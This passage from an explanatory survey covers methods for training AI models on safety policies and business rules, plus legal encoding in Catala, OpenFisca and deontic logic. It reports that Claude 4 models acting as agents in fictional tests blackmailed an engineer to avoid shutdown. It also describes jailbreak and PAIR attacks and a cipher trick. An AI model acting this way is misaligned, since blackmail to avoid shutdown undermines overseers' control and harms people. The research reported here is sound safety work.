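2. For each safety-related prompt, OpenAI puts the specification for that category of request into the system prompt. The model writes a chain of thought that refers to the specification, and then an answer.
3. A reward model with access to the specification scores the results, and OpenAI discards the poor ones.
4. OpenAI deletes the specification from the prompts and runs SFT on what remains.
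5. In RL, the same reward model, again with access to the specification, scores the model's new answers.

Step 4 forces the model to learn the policy by deleting it from the prompt. The target still contains reasoning about the policy, which the model can now reproduce only by recalling the rules from its weights. In one example, a user asks in a simple letter-substitution cipher how to take payments for a porn site so that the police can't trace them. In its chain of thought, the model decodes the message, cites the policy's rule against facilitating wrongdoing, and identifies the cipher as a trick. It then refuses. Unlike with Constitutional AI, a reader can trace the refusal to a rule, at least as the model recalls it.

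OpenAI found that o1 resisted jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training) better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, while refusing fewer harmless requests. Improving one usually worsens the other. The improvement also extended to kinds of request that the safety training had not covered. However, GPT-4o doesn't reason before answering, so comparing it with o1 can't separate the effect of learning the policy from the effect of reasoning.

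The Astral Codex Ten essay *Deliberative Alignment, And The Spec* describes the method as constitutional AI plus chain of thought, and warns against treating the chain of thought as the model's true reasoning. It compares the model to students whose teacher graded their reflections on how they did their homework. They all described careful research but had actually used Wikipedia. To limit this problem, OpenAI selects for good reasoning only in SFT, not in RL. The same problem makes it hard to train a model to give traceable decisions. A reward that ignores citations, like Compliance Reasoner's, doesn't penalise wrong ones, but a reward that scores them would also favour citations that played no part in the decision.

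OpenAI later changed the reward. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe the version behind GPT-5. The earlier training taught models to decide whether a request was allowed and then either comply or refuse, which made the wording of the request too important. The o3 model gave full instructions for igniting a firework compound electrically when the question sounded technical, but refused when a blunter question asked for the same details. GPT-5's reward for an answer is

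r = h × s,

where h is helpfulness and s is compliance with the policy, each scored from 0 to 1. A serious violation scores 0 however helpful it is. If a full answer to a borderline request has h = 1 and s = 0.3, it earns 0.3, while a general answer with h = 0.7 and s = 1 earns 0.7. A bare refusal is safe but earns little.

Yuan and colleagues tested this on two versions of a model that differed only in their safety training. The new reward made answers to ambiguous requests safer. It also raised the helpfulness of safe answers to malicious requests by more than one point on a four-point scale, largely by replacing flat refusals with explanations and alternatives. OpenAI also rewrote part of the policy. The old text on wrongdoing forbade "advice or instructions", while the new criterion is whether an answer would materially lower the barrier to harm. A graded reward needs a policy that distinguishes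 degrees of violation, so the choice of training method can influence what the policy says. Like Compliance Reasoner's reward, this one ignores the reasoning, since both scores depend only on the prompt and the final answer.

Smaller models may benefit less from detailed rules. In *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes*, Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026) built a 500-example version of OpenAI's SFT data and trained two open models on it, each with about eight billion weights. They compared reasoning from a long safety code with reasoning from a short principle and some example cases, which they liken to statutes and precedents. They then attacked the models with PAIR, in which another model keeps rewriting a harmful request until the target model complies. Against Llama-3-8B, PAIR succeeded 44% of the time before training, 38% after training on the long code and 30% after training on the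 cases. For Deepthought-8B, the figures were 84%, 80% and 79%. Models trained on the cases also stayed more helpful on harmless requests.

The cases worked better, but that training data also had much shorter rules, so the shorter length could explain some of the difference. Training Deepthought-8B simply to refuse cut the PAIR attack's success rate to 51%, lower than with either kind of reasoning, but the model also refused many harmless requests.

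### Documents that explain the principles

Anthropic has since trained models on prose about its constitution, including documents with no user or request. The work began with tests in which Claude 4 models, acting as agents in fictional companies, sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) attributes this behaviour to safety training that was almost entirely chat and so did not prepare the models for work with tools.

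The researchers first tried training on about 10,000 scenarios like the tests, in all of which the assistant behaved properly. The average rate of misconduct on three tests fell only from 22% to 15%. They then generated new answers using an extra system prompt instruction that led the model to discuss its ethical obligations, and deleted the instruction before training. With this data, which included the assistant's reasons for declining to misbehave, misconduct fell to about 3%.

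Three million tokens (words or parts of words) of "difficult advice" data cut misconduct to about 1%, matching the largest set of test-like scenarios, which had about 85 million tokens. In this data, the user faces the ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice. To make it, Kutasov and colleagues divided the constitution into sections and generated situations to go with them. Claude drafted a user's prompt for each situation, reviewed it, and wrote an answer under an instruction to follow the constitution. Claude then rewrote the answer with the relevant section in view.

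Most of the benefit came from the final rewrite. Without it, misconduct was 19%, whereas skipping the review of the prompts raised it only to 2%. Checking each answer against the policy therefore seems well worth doing, although a second draft might have improved the answers even without the constitution.

Kutasov and colleagues also used continued pretraining on documents that a model had written about the constitution, mixed with stories about admirable AI characters. This cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. When the researchers recast the documents as chat questions and answers, the model recalled the constitution less accurately. They attribute this to models acquiring most of their knowledge from documents and learning from chat how to use it. The benefit of the documents lasted through later RL on harmlessness. But the models gave different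 answers when asked what "Claude" believes and what "you" believe, so they had learned some facts about Claude without fully applying them to themselves.

A constitution mostly describes character and values, while a company usually needs a model to follow particular clauses. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to the company's case. (Midtraining here means continued pretraining before the model learns to act as an assistant.) They invented a shipping business with a seven-clause charter, in which a dispatcher chooses one of five ships for each route. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open model, on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow the charter, then taught it the job with 8,192 examples in which the charter and the profit motive favoured the same ship.

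On new cases where the charter conflicted with profit, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Baines and colleagues then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones in which the dispatcher put profit first. The figure dropped to 13%, although the model could still recite the charter and still expressed a preference for rules over profit. Companies that train on records of their employees' decisions could see a similar effect, because the records will include waived rules. Real records would probably be less damaging than the experiment suggests, since they also include employees enforcing a rule at the company's or the customer's expense. In the experiment, the other 98% of the examples gave no evidence about whether the charter or profit came first.

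In another test, the fine-tuning examples demonstrated five of the clauses, and the documents covered all seven. The models learned the five perfectly, with or without the documents. On the other two, GLM-4.5-Air complied 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a version that had not trained on the charter, and Gemma 3 27B complied 37% of the time, compared with 26%. The gain shrank further when the documents described the two clauses without showing anyone following them.

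Other results on document training are mixed. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) report that two models with identical fine-tuning can adopt different values if they first train on documents about different specifications. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that the effects of documents depicting misaligned AI tended to disappear after reasoning training, and that documents depicting aligned AI made no substantial difference on realistic chat and agent tests.

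The disagreement may come from the training that follows the documents. In Anthropic's experiments, the later RL on harmlessness pushed in the same direction as the documents, and Baines and colleagues also find that documents help when the later training agrees with them. In their experiment, the charter documents had much less influence after RL on the ambiguous task than after SFT. Some models quoted the charter in their reasoning and then chose the more profitable ship. A company that needs a model to follow a clause should therefore include training examples of that clause being followed, however well the documents explain it.

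### Internalising a business policy

Companies can save money by keeping long policies out of the prompt. *Analyzing and Internalizing Complex Policy Documents for LLM Agents* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), from the University of Illinois and Amazon, reports that policy prompts already reach about 50,000 tokens. At that length, a million requests include 50 billion tokens of policy, although a company can save some of the cost by storing the processed prompt for reuse. Some policies are too long for the model to accept.

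Having the policy in the prompt doesn't guarantee compliance either. In τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, Claude Sonnet 4 correctly moved a customer's return flight but then charged her for a second checked bag. The policy in the prompt gave her two free bags because she was a silver member flying economy.

Liu and colleagues define the aim of internalisation as

M(q, I, P) ≈ M(q, I, id),

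where M is the model, q is the customer's request, I is a set of general instructions and P is the policy. The trained model should do without P what the original does with it. A short identifier such as "#Policy-1356X" takes the place of the text. It appears throughout the training data, so it can serve as a cue for recalling the right policy, and in practice a separate routing system would choose it for each request. Training one model on four policies at once barely changed its scores. *Multimodal Policy Internalization for Conversational Agents* (2025) sets the same goal for policies that include images, without the identifier, and its training method adds an RL stage.

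To create the training data, the model first sorts the policy's rules by how an agent has to use them. The examples here come from τ-bench's airline policy.

| Type of rule | Example | Data made for it |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | Refunds arrive in five to seven business days | Paraphrases, questions and answers |
| Behavioural | List the details and get a "yes" before changing a booking | The same, plus about 1,000 demonstrations per rule |
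| Simple conditional | Cancel a trip only if no part of it has been flown | Paraphrases, questions on every branch, simulated cases |
| Complex conditional | Free bags depend on membership tier and cabin | The same, with simulated cases making up most of the data |

These types differ from the kinds of norm in a statute. The refund rule counts as factual because the agent only has to repeat it, but it is also a promise to the customer and sets a deadline that the payments department has to meet.

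The sorting also misses rules. Liu and colleagues checked it by hand on τ-bench and found that it caught every complex conditional rule, but only 60% of the factual rules and 55% of the behavioural ones. They left these errors uncorrected to test the method without human help. When the sorting misses a rule, the method generates no paraphrases or demonstrations of it, and the model can learn it only from completed tasks that happen to involve it.

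Continued pretraining uses all of this material and records of completed tasks, called trajectories. Each trajectory contains the request, the reasoning, every tool call and the results. SFT then uses only the trajectories.

### Nested conditions

Liu and colleagues tested the method mainly on artificial policies so that they could control how complicated the rules were. In the setting below, a policy defines five tasks, each requiring five values that the agent calculates from customer records. A value might be the largest of four numbers, or one number if a condition holds and another if it doesn't. The depth is the number of conditions nested inside one another. An agent succeeds only if it gets everything right. The table shows success rates with the policy in context, and without it after training on 30,000 trajectories.

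| Model | Depth | Policy in context | SFT only | Continued pretraining and SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 1 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2 | 0.62 | 0.42 | 0.57 |
| Qwen3-32B | 3 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 0.47 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1 | 0.07 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 2 | 0.04 | 0.59 | 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 3 | 0.01 | 0.52 | 0.85 |

Internalisation slightly worsened the performance of Qwen3-32B, which was the stronger model before training. At depth three, it succeeded 53% of the time with the policy in the prompt, 36% after SFT and 47% after the full method. These scores look low because success requires getting all five values right. If errors on the values were independent and nothing else went wrong, a 47% success rate would mean getting each value right about 86% of the time. The internalised model also did worse than the prompted one when the policy changed and on questions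 about what the policy said.

Qwen2.5-32B shows the opposite pattern, rising from 1% to 85%. But it had failed almost completely even at depth one, so much of the improvement probably came from learning to do the tasks at all. A fairer comparison would fine-tune the model in the same way but keep the policy in its prompt, but the reported results don't include one.

Liu and colleagues suggest that Qwen3-32B gained less because fine-tuning disrupted skills it already had. The reasoning in the trajectories followed a pattern that the researchers had written, which may not have suited the model. When Qwen3-32B learned from its own reasoning instead, SFT alone reached 0.46 and the full method reached 0.58, slightly above the 0.53 it scored with the policy in context. (The table with these results gives the setting as three tasks and depth five, but its other numbers match those for five tasks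 and depth three, so the labels are probably swapped.)

Deeper rules need more data because each added condition can double the number of branches. One yes-or-no condition gives two branches, and three nested conditions can give eight. A task with five three-condition rules then has up to 32,768 combinations, compared with 32 if each rule has one condition. A model that learns each rule separately doesn't need an example of every combination, but it needs enough examples of each branch, and some branches rarely come up in ordinary requests. An airline may rarely serve a gold member in basic economy, and a random sample of home sales would contain few people like the job mover in section 121, who sold another home within two years and is now moving for work.

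The results for Qwen2.5-32B fit this explanation. Supervised fine-tuning on 5,000 trajectories gave a success rate of 80% at depth one, but even 30,000 trajectories gave only 52% at depth three. With continued pretraining added, 5,000 trajectories gave 63% at depth three. Simulated cases help because they can be written to cover each branch of a rule, including branches that customers haven't yet raised.

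The method saves on trajectories, which are harder to collect than simulated cases, but not on total data. It generates 5,000 simulated cases for each conditional rule, or up to 125,000 for a policy with five tasks and five values per task. For Qwen3-32B at depth three, leaving out the simulated cases lowered success from 0.39 to 0.32 with 10,000 trajectories, but only from 0.47 to 0.44 with 30,000. All the results come from single runs, so the smaller difference could be due to chance.

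The artificial policies also leave out much of what makes real ones difficult. Their rules are mostly arithmetic, and the sample policy contains no vague phrases like "unforeseen circumstances". τ-bench is more realistic, although Liu and colleagues simplified it by having the customer state the whole request at the start. They ran Qwen3-32B on the 500 training tasks and kept its 282 successes as SFT data. On the retail test, the model succeeded 26.96% of the time with the policy in context, 23.48% after SFT alone and 28.70% after the full method. These percentages fit 31, 27 and 33 successes out of 115 tasks, so the full method beat prompting by two tasks, too few to count as an improvement. But its input was 34.8% shorter, so the company would get about the same success rate with less computation per request.

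## Encoding statutes as programs in Catala and OpenFisca

The models that Liu and colleagues trained often got nested conditions wrong. An ordinary computer program handles them easily because it takes the same branch every time it gets the same inputs. The hard part is writing the program. A formal encoding translates a legal text into a program or a set of logical rules that a machine can execute. Publishing or maintaining legislation in that form is called rules as code. Two open-source tools for this are Catala, a programming language that researchers at the French institute Inria designed with lawyers, and OpenFisca, a Python platform for calculating taxes and benefits. Neither involves training a model. Liane Huttner, a lawyer on the Catala project, explained in Panthéon-Sorbonne's *Interview with Denis Merigoux and Liane Huttner on the CATALA project* that the team has no dataset and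 changes the program when the law changes.

Tax and benefits agencies have run laws as programs for decades, usually in code that lawyers can't read. In *Catala*, Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko (2021) blame the gap between legal text and code for expensive failures. French military pay includes 174 bonuses and supplements, and the state had to scrap the software that calculated it after three attempts to modernise it. Some military families received a paycheck of three cents. In French agencies, lawyers typically write a detailed prose specification, which programmers then implement, often without looking at the statute. Programmers told the researchers that they then spent hours on the phone with the lawyers clarifying the specification.

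### Writing the code beside the law

A Catala file contains the text of the statute, with the code for each paragraph directly below that paragraph. A programmer writes the code together with a lawyer, who checks it against the text. When Congress amends a paragraph, the programmer can look below it for the affected code.

Before writing any rules, the programmer declares the facts that the program needs. Section 121 does not list its inputs, so Merigoux and colleagues had to work them out: the gain, the date of sale, the periods of ownership and residence, any earlier sales, and the type of tax return. They then divided the program into scopes, which are blocks of code that calculate some values from others, much like functions. One scope covers a single person and another covers a tax return, which may include two people. This division helps with paragraph (b)(2)(B), which applies to couples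 who fail the test for the $500,000 cap. Their cap is the sum of the caps that the spouses would have had if they had not married, so the program has to run part of the calculation separately for each spouse.

Declaring the inputs also exposes questions that a reader of the statute can overlook. Catala has no built-in year, so the programmer has to specify how many days are in "2 years". Merigoux and colleagues chose 730, citing a Treasury regulation. They also stored the periods of ownership and the periods of residence in separate lists, because the two don't have to overlap.

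### Defaults and exceptions

Programmers usually list the special cases first and end with a rule for everything else. Statutes like section 121 do the opposite. Default logic suits this way of drafting, because it allows a conclusion to be drawn by default and withdrawn when an exception applies. A default has the form

a : b₁, …, bₙ / c

and means that if a holds, and each b is consistent with the known facts, then c follows. For section 121(a), a could be "the seller owned and lived in the home for two years", b "the seller has not excluded another gain in the last two years", and c "the gain is excluded". Someone who then learns of an earlier sale has to withdraw c. In classical logic, a new fact never removes a conclusion, and Grimmelmann (2022), in *Programming Languages and Law*, points out that this makes exceptions cumbersome to write in languages such as Prolog. Prioritised default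 logic adds an order of precedence among the defaults. Sarah Lawsky, a tax law professor whose work prompted the Catala project, argues that this version fits statutes best.

Catala writes a default as

⟨e₁, …, eₙ | p :- c⟩

where the e's are exceptions, p is the precondition and c is the consequence. Each exception can be a default with exceptions of its own. The program evaluates the exceptions first:

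| Exceptions that apply | Precondition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | True | The consequence c |
| None | False | Empty |
| Exactly one | Not evaluated | The value of that exception |
| Two or more | Not evaluated | Conflict error |

When an exception doesn't apply, its result is empty and the program falls back on the general rule. If no rule supplies a value that the program needs, such as an amount of money, the program stops with an error. Catala treats yes-or-no conditions as false until a rule makes them true, so they don't cause this error.

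A Catala program stops whenever two rules conflict. *Conditional definitions and exceptions*, a chapter of the official Catala manual, gives an example from a fictional tax code. Article 3 sets a 15% rate for people with more than two children, and Article 4 exempts people who earn less than $10,000. For someone who fits both descriptions, the program prints an error that points to the two articles. To resolve the conflict, the programmer needs a legal decision about which article prevails.

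The programmer records the decision in the code with the keyword "exception". An earlier design of Catala compared priorities at run time. Merigoux and colleagues abandoned that design because it made the language nearly impossible to explain, and the French and American statutes they studied didn't require it.

### Section 121 as a program

The fragment below is a simplified version of the 2021 encoding, with (b)(3) written out. It omits the declarations, and a full Catala file would have the statute's text under each heading. For a joint return, person1 must be a spouse who owned the home.

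```
# (a) Exclusion
scope Person:
  rule owned under condition days_owned >= 730 day
  consequence fulfilled
  rule used under condition days_used >= 730 day
  consequence fulfilled
  definition uncapped equals
    if owned and used then gain else $0

# (b)(1) In general
scope TaxReturn:
  definition cap equals $250,000
  definition excluded equals
    if person1.uncapped >= cap then cap
    else person1.uncapped

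# (b)(2)(A) $500,000 limitation for certain joint returns
scope TaxReturn:
  exception definition cap under condition
    joint_return
    and (person1.owned or person2.owned)
    and (person1.used and person2.used)
    and not (person1.barred or person2.barred)
  consequence equals $500,000

# (b)(3) Application to only 1 sale every 2 years
scope Person:
  rule barred under condition
    exists sale among earlier_sales_under_a such that
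      date_of_sale - sale < 730 day
  consequence fulfilled
  exception definition uncapped under condition barred
  consequence equals $0
```

The variables days_owned and days_used count only days in the five years before the sale. Two of the four sales from the first section, each with a gain of $300,000, give these results:

| Variable | Married couple | Recent seller |
|---|---|---|
| barred | False for both spouses | True, since the earlier sale was about 548 days ago |
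| uncapped | $300,000, under (a) | $0, under (b)(3) |
| cap | $500,000, under (b)(2)(A) | $250,000, under (b)(1) |
| excluded | $300,000 | $0 |
| Taxable gain | $0 | $300,000 |

Both answers are right, and each step has a paragraph beside it. Catala's interpreter can produce this kind of log during testing, showing where each default it used appears in the code and the statute. The log records the steps that produced the answer, which a language model's written reasoning may not do.

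The program still depends on people entering the right facts. Whoever fills in earlier_sales_under_a has to leave out any sale the seller elected to keep outside section 121, because the code cannot check for that election.

The fragment gives the wrong result for the job mover. It has no variable for the reason behind a sale, so it treats this seller like the recent seller and allows no exclusion, although subsection (c) allows $187,500. The program reports no error because omitting a provision does not create a conflict. The 2021 encoding also omits (c), ending at (b)(4). It is about 350 lines long, including the text of the law, and took four two-hour sessions with tax lawyers. Merigoux and colleagues estimate that it covers 15% of the section. They describe the rest as a long tail of special cases that should pose no problem, which is plausible, but the job mover's case is one of them.

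Adding (c) could easily cause a conflict. If the programmer makes it an exception to (a), as (b)(3) is, then for the job mover (b)(3) sets the uncapped exclusion to $0 and (c) sets it to $300,000, so the program stops. The programmer has to make (c) an exception to (b)(3) instead, and add another exception that reduces the cap to 18/24 × $250,000. Because Catala evaluates exceptions before preconditions, the same code would also cover people whom (b)(3) does not bar but who fail the two-year tests.

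### Checking the compiler and the code

Before a Catala program can run inside an agency's software, a compiler has to translate it into an ordinary programming language. The most delicate step replaces Catala's defaults with standard programming constructs. Merigoux and colleagues proved this step correct using F*, a proof assistant, software that checks each step of a mathematical proof. They showed that if a default gives a certain value in Catala, the translated code gives the corresponding value. The proof took one person a month and about 3,500 lines. The theorem they would normally have proved was false for their translation, so they proved a variant.

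The proof doesn't cover every feature of the language, and the working compiler uses a separate copy of the translation, about 100 lines long, which the researchers compared with the proved version by eye. More importantly, the proof doesn't show that the Catala code matches the law. If a programmer types 370 days instead of 730, the compiler will translate the mistake. The paper's abstract calls the result "correct-by-construction", but that can only be true relative to the Catala code.

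Lawyers therefore have to check the code against the statute. Merigoux and colleagues tested whether they could do this, using 18 law graduate students in Paris who had never programmed before. After a 45-minute introduction, the students spent ten minutes reading the code for section 121(a) and answered a questionnaire. They answered it again after 15 minutes of questions and discussion. In the second round, seven said they could certify that the code did exactly what the law says.

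The researchers had planted a bug by reversing an inequality, and only two of those seven spotted it. The researchers call this very encouraging for such a short course, but the other five, despite their legal training, were willing to certify code that was wrong. Experienced tax lawyers would probably do better, since the students were reading an unfamiliar American statute. A few test cases might well have exposed the bug, but the result is still a good reason not to rely on reading alone.

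A larger trial covered French family benefits, which are set out in 27 articles of the Social Security Code and various executive orders. The encoding took about 1,500 lines, again including the text of the law. Merigoux and colleagues compared its results with those of the official online simulator on some test cases and found no differences. But the simulator couldn't handle children in the care of social services, so they read its source code, which was part of OpenFisca. They found that it omitted article L755-12, under which the income cap does not apply to families with one child in overseas territories. The OpenFisca code was corrected after they reported the error.

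This bug was in an official simulator that estimates what families will receive. A table in *Turning Tax Law into Computer Code* (Merigoux, 2022) lists the family benefits agency as running its own 6.9 million lines of COBOL, an old business programming language. The error may therefore have misinformed families without changing what they were paid.

Comparing two independent encodings is a useful check because different people are unlikely to make all the same mistakes. *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* (2026) applies this idea to several formalisations of the same law, without needing an approved version to compare them with. Better test cases would also help. *CUTECat* (2024) presents a tool that runs a Catala program on one set of inputs, records the conditions it meets, and uses them to find inputs that lead down other branches. The tool can reach rare combinations that nobody would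 think to test, but it can't detect that an article was left out of the encoding.

### OpenFisca

The developers of OpenFisca designed it for microsimulation, in which analysts apply tax and benefit rules to each member of a large simulated population to see what the rules cost and whom they affect. The same code can calculate the result for one real person. An encoding has five main parts:

| Part | Meaning | Example for section 121 |
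|---|---|---|
| Entity | A person or group that the rules apply to | A seller, a tax return |
| Variable | A fact about an entity, which the user enters or a formula calculates | Days of ownership, the excluded gain |
| Period | The time for which a value holds | The day of the sale |
| Parameter | A number in the law, stored with the date it took effect | $250,000 |
| Formula | Python code that calculates a variable for a given period | The choice between the two caps |

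The caps in section 121 could look like this in OpenFisca:

```
class section_121_cap(Variable):
    value_type = float
    entity = TaxReturn
    definition_period = DAY

    def formula(tax_return, period, parameters):
        caps = parameters(period).section_121
        qualifies = tax_return("meets_b2A", period)
        return where(qualifies, caps.joint, caps.general)
```

Each variable holds a column of values, one for every tax return in the population, and "where" picks the right cap for each. This makes calculations for large populations fast, but it prevents programmers from using Python's "if" and "not" in the usual way.

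The formula also shows that OpenFisca, unlike Catala, handles an exception as a branch inside a formula. To add the $500,000 cap for surviving spouses in (b)(4), a programmer would edit this formula and put one "where" inside another. In Catala, the programmer would write a new exception under (b)(4) without changing the code for (b)(1). If two branches of the OpenFisca formula both apply, the outer one wins and the user sees an ordinary number. Catala would stop and report a conflict unless the programmer had ranked the two exceptions. OpenFisca's approach works well when the programmer has understood how the exceptions fit together, but it gives no warning when they haven't.

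OpenFisca is better suited to testing proposals. Analysts can write a change to the law as a "reform" and run the same population with and without it. For the stalled bill that would double both caps, the reform would replace two parameters. The single seller's taxable gain would fall from $50,000 to zero. The recent seller would still owe tax on $300,000, because doubling the cap doesn't remove the bar in (b)(3). If the encoding included (c), the job mover's cap would rise to $375,000, which is more than the gain. Analysts could estimate the lost revenue by running the reform on a realistic population of sellers.

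### A trial with Canadian pensions

*Using OpenFisca to Power Expert Systems in the Canadian Public Service* (Morris, 2022) describes a more demanding use. Service Canada, which delivers federal benefits, was building a web tool to tell people whether they qualified for four benefits under the Old Age Security Act and how much they would get. Morris encoded the relevant parts of the Act in OpenFisca as an alternative to the conventional code behind the tool. The encoding had to produce explanations that referred to the Act, handle missing facts, and identify which further facts mattered.

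On its own, OpenFisca can't distinguish "unknown" from "zero", so it replaces missing numbers with zero, missing conditions with false and missing dates with 1 January 1970. In one example, a February 2022 query for a person's age returns 52 because no date of birth was given. An encoding of section 121 could fail in the same way. If nobody asked the recent seller about earlier sales, OpenFisca would default to none and allow an exclusion of $250,000. The Catala fragment would stop when it needed the missing list of sales.

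OpenFisca also has a debugging feature that lists the variables and parameters behind each result, and Morris used it to build explanations. To make provisions appear in the list, he had to turn every relevant section, subsection and condition into a variable. Each variable also needed a second variable to record whether its value was known. The formulas for these second variables take some thought. For example, if a benefit requires a person to be both a minor and a citizen, the answer is known to be no as soon as either condition is known to be false, but it is known to be yes only if both are known to be true.

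The resulting program gave the answers Service Canada needed. When the only input was an age of 65, the output was a request for more information. After the person's citizenship, income and 20 years of residence in Canada were added, the output was that the person was eligible. Changing the place of residence to Greece changed the answer to "conditionally eligible", depending on Canada's agreement with Greece.

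But the code was long and repetitive, with about two lines for every word of legislation. Morris had needed only half a line per word in an earlier project, which encoded a section of Singapore law in the logic programming language s(CASP). The two projects encoded different laws, so the fourfold difference is only a rough guide. The twins also duplicated the logic of the Act, so programmers could make each mistake in two places. Morris concluded that the approach is unwise in most cases and recommended using OpenFisca for microsimulation and for simple web tools that don't need explanations.

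OpenFisca is also limited because its formulas only run from facts to results, so it can't determine, for example, whether anyone living outside Canada could ever qualify for a particular benefit. An analyst could generate a large random population and look for such a person, but finding none wouldn't prove that none could exist. A logic program might settle the question.

### Use in government

OpenFisca has the longer record in public services. By 2022, it had packages of varying quality for countries including France, Italy, Senegal, New Zealand and Uruguay. The French benefits simulator Mes Aides, featured in Digital Government Hub's *Rules as Code Demo Day*, used open-source rules for more than 600 benefits. The government launched it in 2014 and merged it into a broader platform in 2020 after internal disputes over authority, according to Digital Government Hub's *Project Snapshot*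 (2022). These tools estimate benefits and analyse policy, so a mistake in them does less direct harm than one in the system that makes the payments.

Catala's developers intend it for the payment systems themselves. They wrote their introduction to Catala for agencies that need to cover every situation in a law, and they recommend other tools for simplified economic models or chatbots that answer basic questions. OCaml's *catala Documentation* lists the language under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets agencies use and modify it. Replacing an agency's existing software is slow, though. France's income tax calculation relied on M, an in-house language from 1990, and *A Modern Compiler for the French Tax Code* describes an effort to modernise that system instead of rewriting the calculation in Catala.

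### Choices that encoders make

Different people can turn the same simple rule into very different programs. Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Greg Conti showed this in an experiment that Hartzog and Conti presented at a Stanford conference, covered in Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013). According to the Oxford Uehiro Centre, they asked 52 programmers to automate speed limit enforcement using data from a sensor in a real car. All the programmers had the same speeds and limits, but some of their programs issued no tickets for the drive, while others issued one for every sensor reading above the limit.

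A speed limit doesn't specify how to count offences, because a police officer with a speed gun rarely has to decide. *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013) excerpts the study, in which the programmers had to decide, among other things, whether each reading was a separate offence, whether consecutive readings made up a single one, and whether speeding for longer was more serious. They worked without the lawyers a Catala team would have, so the experiment probably overstates how far professional encodings would diverge, although it also used one of the simplest rules in the law.

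Encoding section 121 involves similar choices. The regulation that Merigoux and colleagues cite for a 365-day year concerns the ownership and use tests, so it is less clear that the two-year period in (b)(3) is also 730 days. Suppose someone excludes the gain on a home sold on 2 March 2023 and sells another on 1 March 2025. A calendar period of two years ending on the second date includes the first sale, so the seller can't exclude the second gain. Because 2024 was a leap year, a 730-day period starts one day too late to include the first sale, and the fragment above would allow an exclusion of up to $250,000. Small slips matter too. An informal sketch of (a) in Merigoux's 2022 slides requires more than two years of ownership, but the statute requires two years or more. The Catala code later in the slides is correct.

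Merigoux and others studied such choices in a working system, French housing benefits. The agency would not share Cristal, the program that calculates the benefits, so they wrote their own version and interviewed the officials who draft the rules. They turned 106 pages of law into 7,000 lines of code, which took 50 hours of programming with a lawyer and another 120 hours of legal research and other programming. *Rules, Computation and Politics* identifies three kinds of choice that developers make without anyone noticing, which it calls imprecision, simplification and invisibilization. It also found that nobody in the administration had an overview of the whole area of law.

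The law itself contained mistakes. An executive order gave one amount as €459 instead of €59.47 and left out a table of parameters. The government corrected both in July 2022, after the team reported them. The study treats such errors as a normal part of how agencies write rules. An encoder who copied the order exactly would have calculated the wrong benefit, as would a language model trained on it, so someone has to notice that a number makes no sense. Writing a program makes that more likely because it forces people to go through the text line by line.

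Both tools work best on rules that calculate an amount or decide eligibility from definite facts. Grimmelmann argues that formal languages suit areas of law that use precise rules instead of broad standards, where people value clarity and the same structures recur. Catala's developers urge caution about automating anything other than taxes and social benefits. An encoding of subsection (c) could calculate the reduced cap, but a person would first have to decide whether the seller's circumstances were unforeseen and enter the answer as true or false. The log could then show that the cap followed from that answer, but not why the answer was right.

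Many legal texts also set out what people must or must not do, and what happens if they disobey. A Catala or OpenFisca program can calculate a fine, but neither tool has a built-in way to represent a duty, a breach, or a new duty that arises from the breach.

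## Checking compliance with deontic logic

A duty can still bind someone who has violated it. Under Article 33(1) of the GDPR, an organisation that discovers a leak of personal data generally has 72 hours to notify the regulator. If it misses the deadline, it still has to notify the regulator and must also give reasons for the delay. By contrast, Section 121 caps the single seller's exclusion at $250,000, and a tax return that claims $300,000 just contains a wrong figure.

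Philosophers developed deontic logic, the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition, to reason about what ought to happen whether or not it does. A program that checks conduct has to record both what someone ought to have done and what they did, and allow the two to differ. It also has to separate exceptions, which cancel a duty, from violations, which leave the duty in force and may create another.

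### The contrary-to-duty problem

Georg Henrik von Wright published the founding system of deontic logic in 1951. Standard deontic logic, which grew out of it, adds an operator O to ordinary logic. O p means that p is obligatory, and it is true if p holds in every ideal world, a possible world where nobody violates a duty. A prohibition, F p, is O ¬p. A permission, P p, is ¬O ¬p, the absence of a prohibition. Since the actual world may not be ideal, O p doesn't imply p. The axioms in *On How Kelsenian Jurisprudence and Intuitionistic Logic help to avoid Contrary-to-Duty paradoxes* (2018) rule out conflicting duties, since they imply ¬(O p ∧ O ¬p).

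In 1963 Roderick Chisholm found four compatible statements that this logic treats as contradictory. The version below follows *Deontic modality based on preference* (2014).

| Statement | Formula |
|---|---|
| Jones ought to go and help his neighbours | O g |
| It ought to be that if Jones goes, he tells them he is coming | O (g → t) |
| If Jones doesn't go, he ought not to tell them he is coming | ¬g → O ¬t |
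| Jones doesn't go | ¬g |

In every ideal world Jones goes, and in every ideal world where he goes he also tells them, so the first two statements give O t. The last two give O ¬t, which contradicts it. Writing the second statement as g → O t removes the contradiction, but that statement is then true merely because Jones stays at home. Any other claim about what he ought to do if he goes would be true for the same reason.

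The third statement is a contrary-to-duty obligation, a duty that arises because someone violated another duty. Ideal worlds contain no violations, so they don't show what someone ought to do after one. This is a serious gap for legal uses because penalties, remedies and interest on late payments all involve contrary-to-duty obligations. In James Forrester's later, starker example, people ought not to kill, but anyone who kills ought to kill gently. Killing gently is a way of killing, so in standard deontic logic a killer's duty to kill gently implies a duty to kill.

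Logicians have proposed many repairs. *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* (2025) lists some from the past fifty years, including obligation operators with a built-in condition, logics that track when each duty holds, and orderings of the possible situations. *A logic for default deontic reasoning* (2025) derives a duty only if it is consistent with the facts. That prevents the contradiction, but a compliance checker needs to keep the violated duty to report the violation.

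### Defeasible deontic logic

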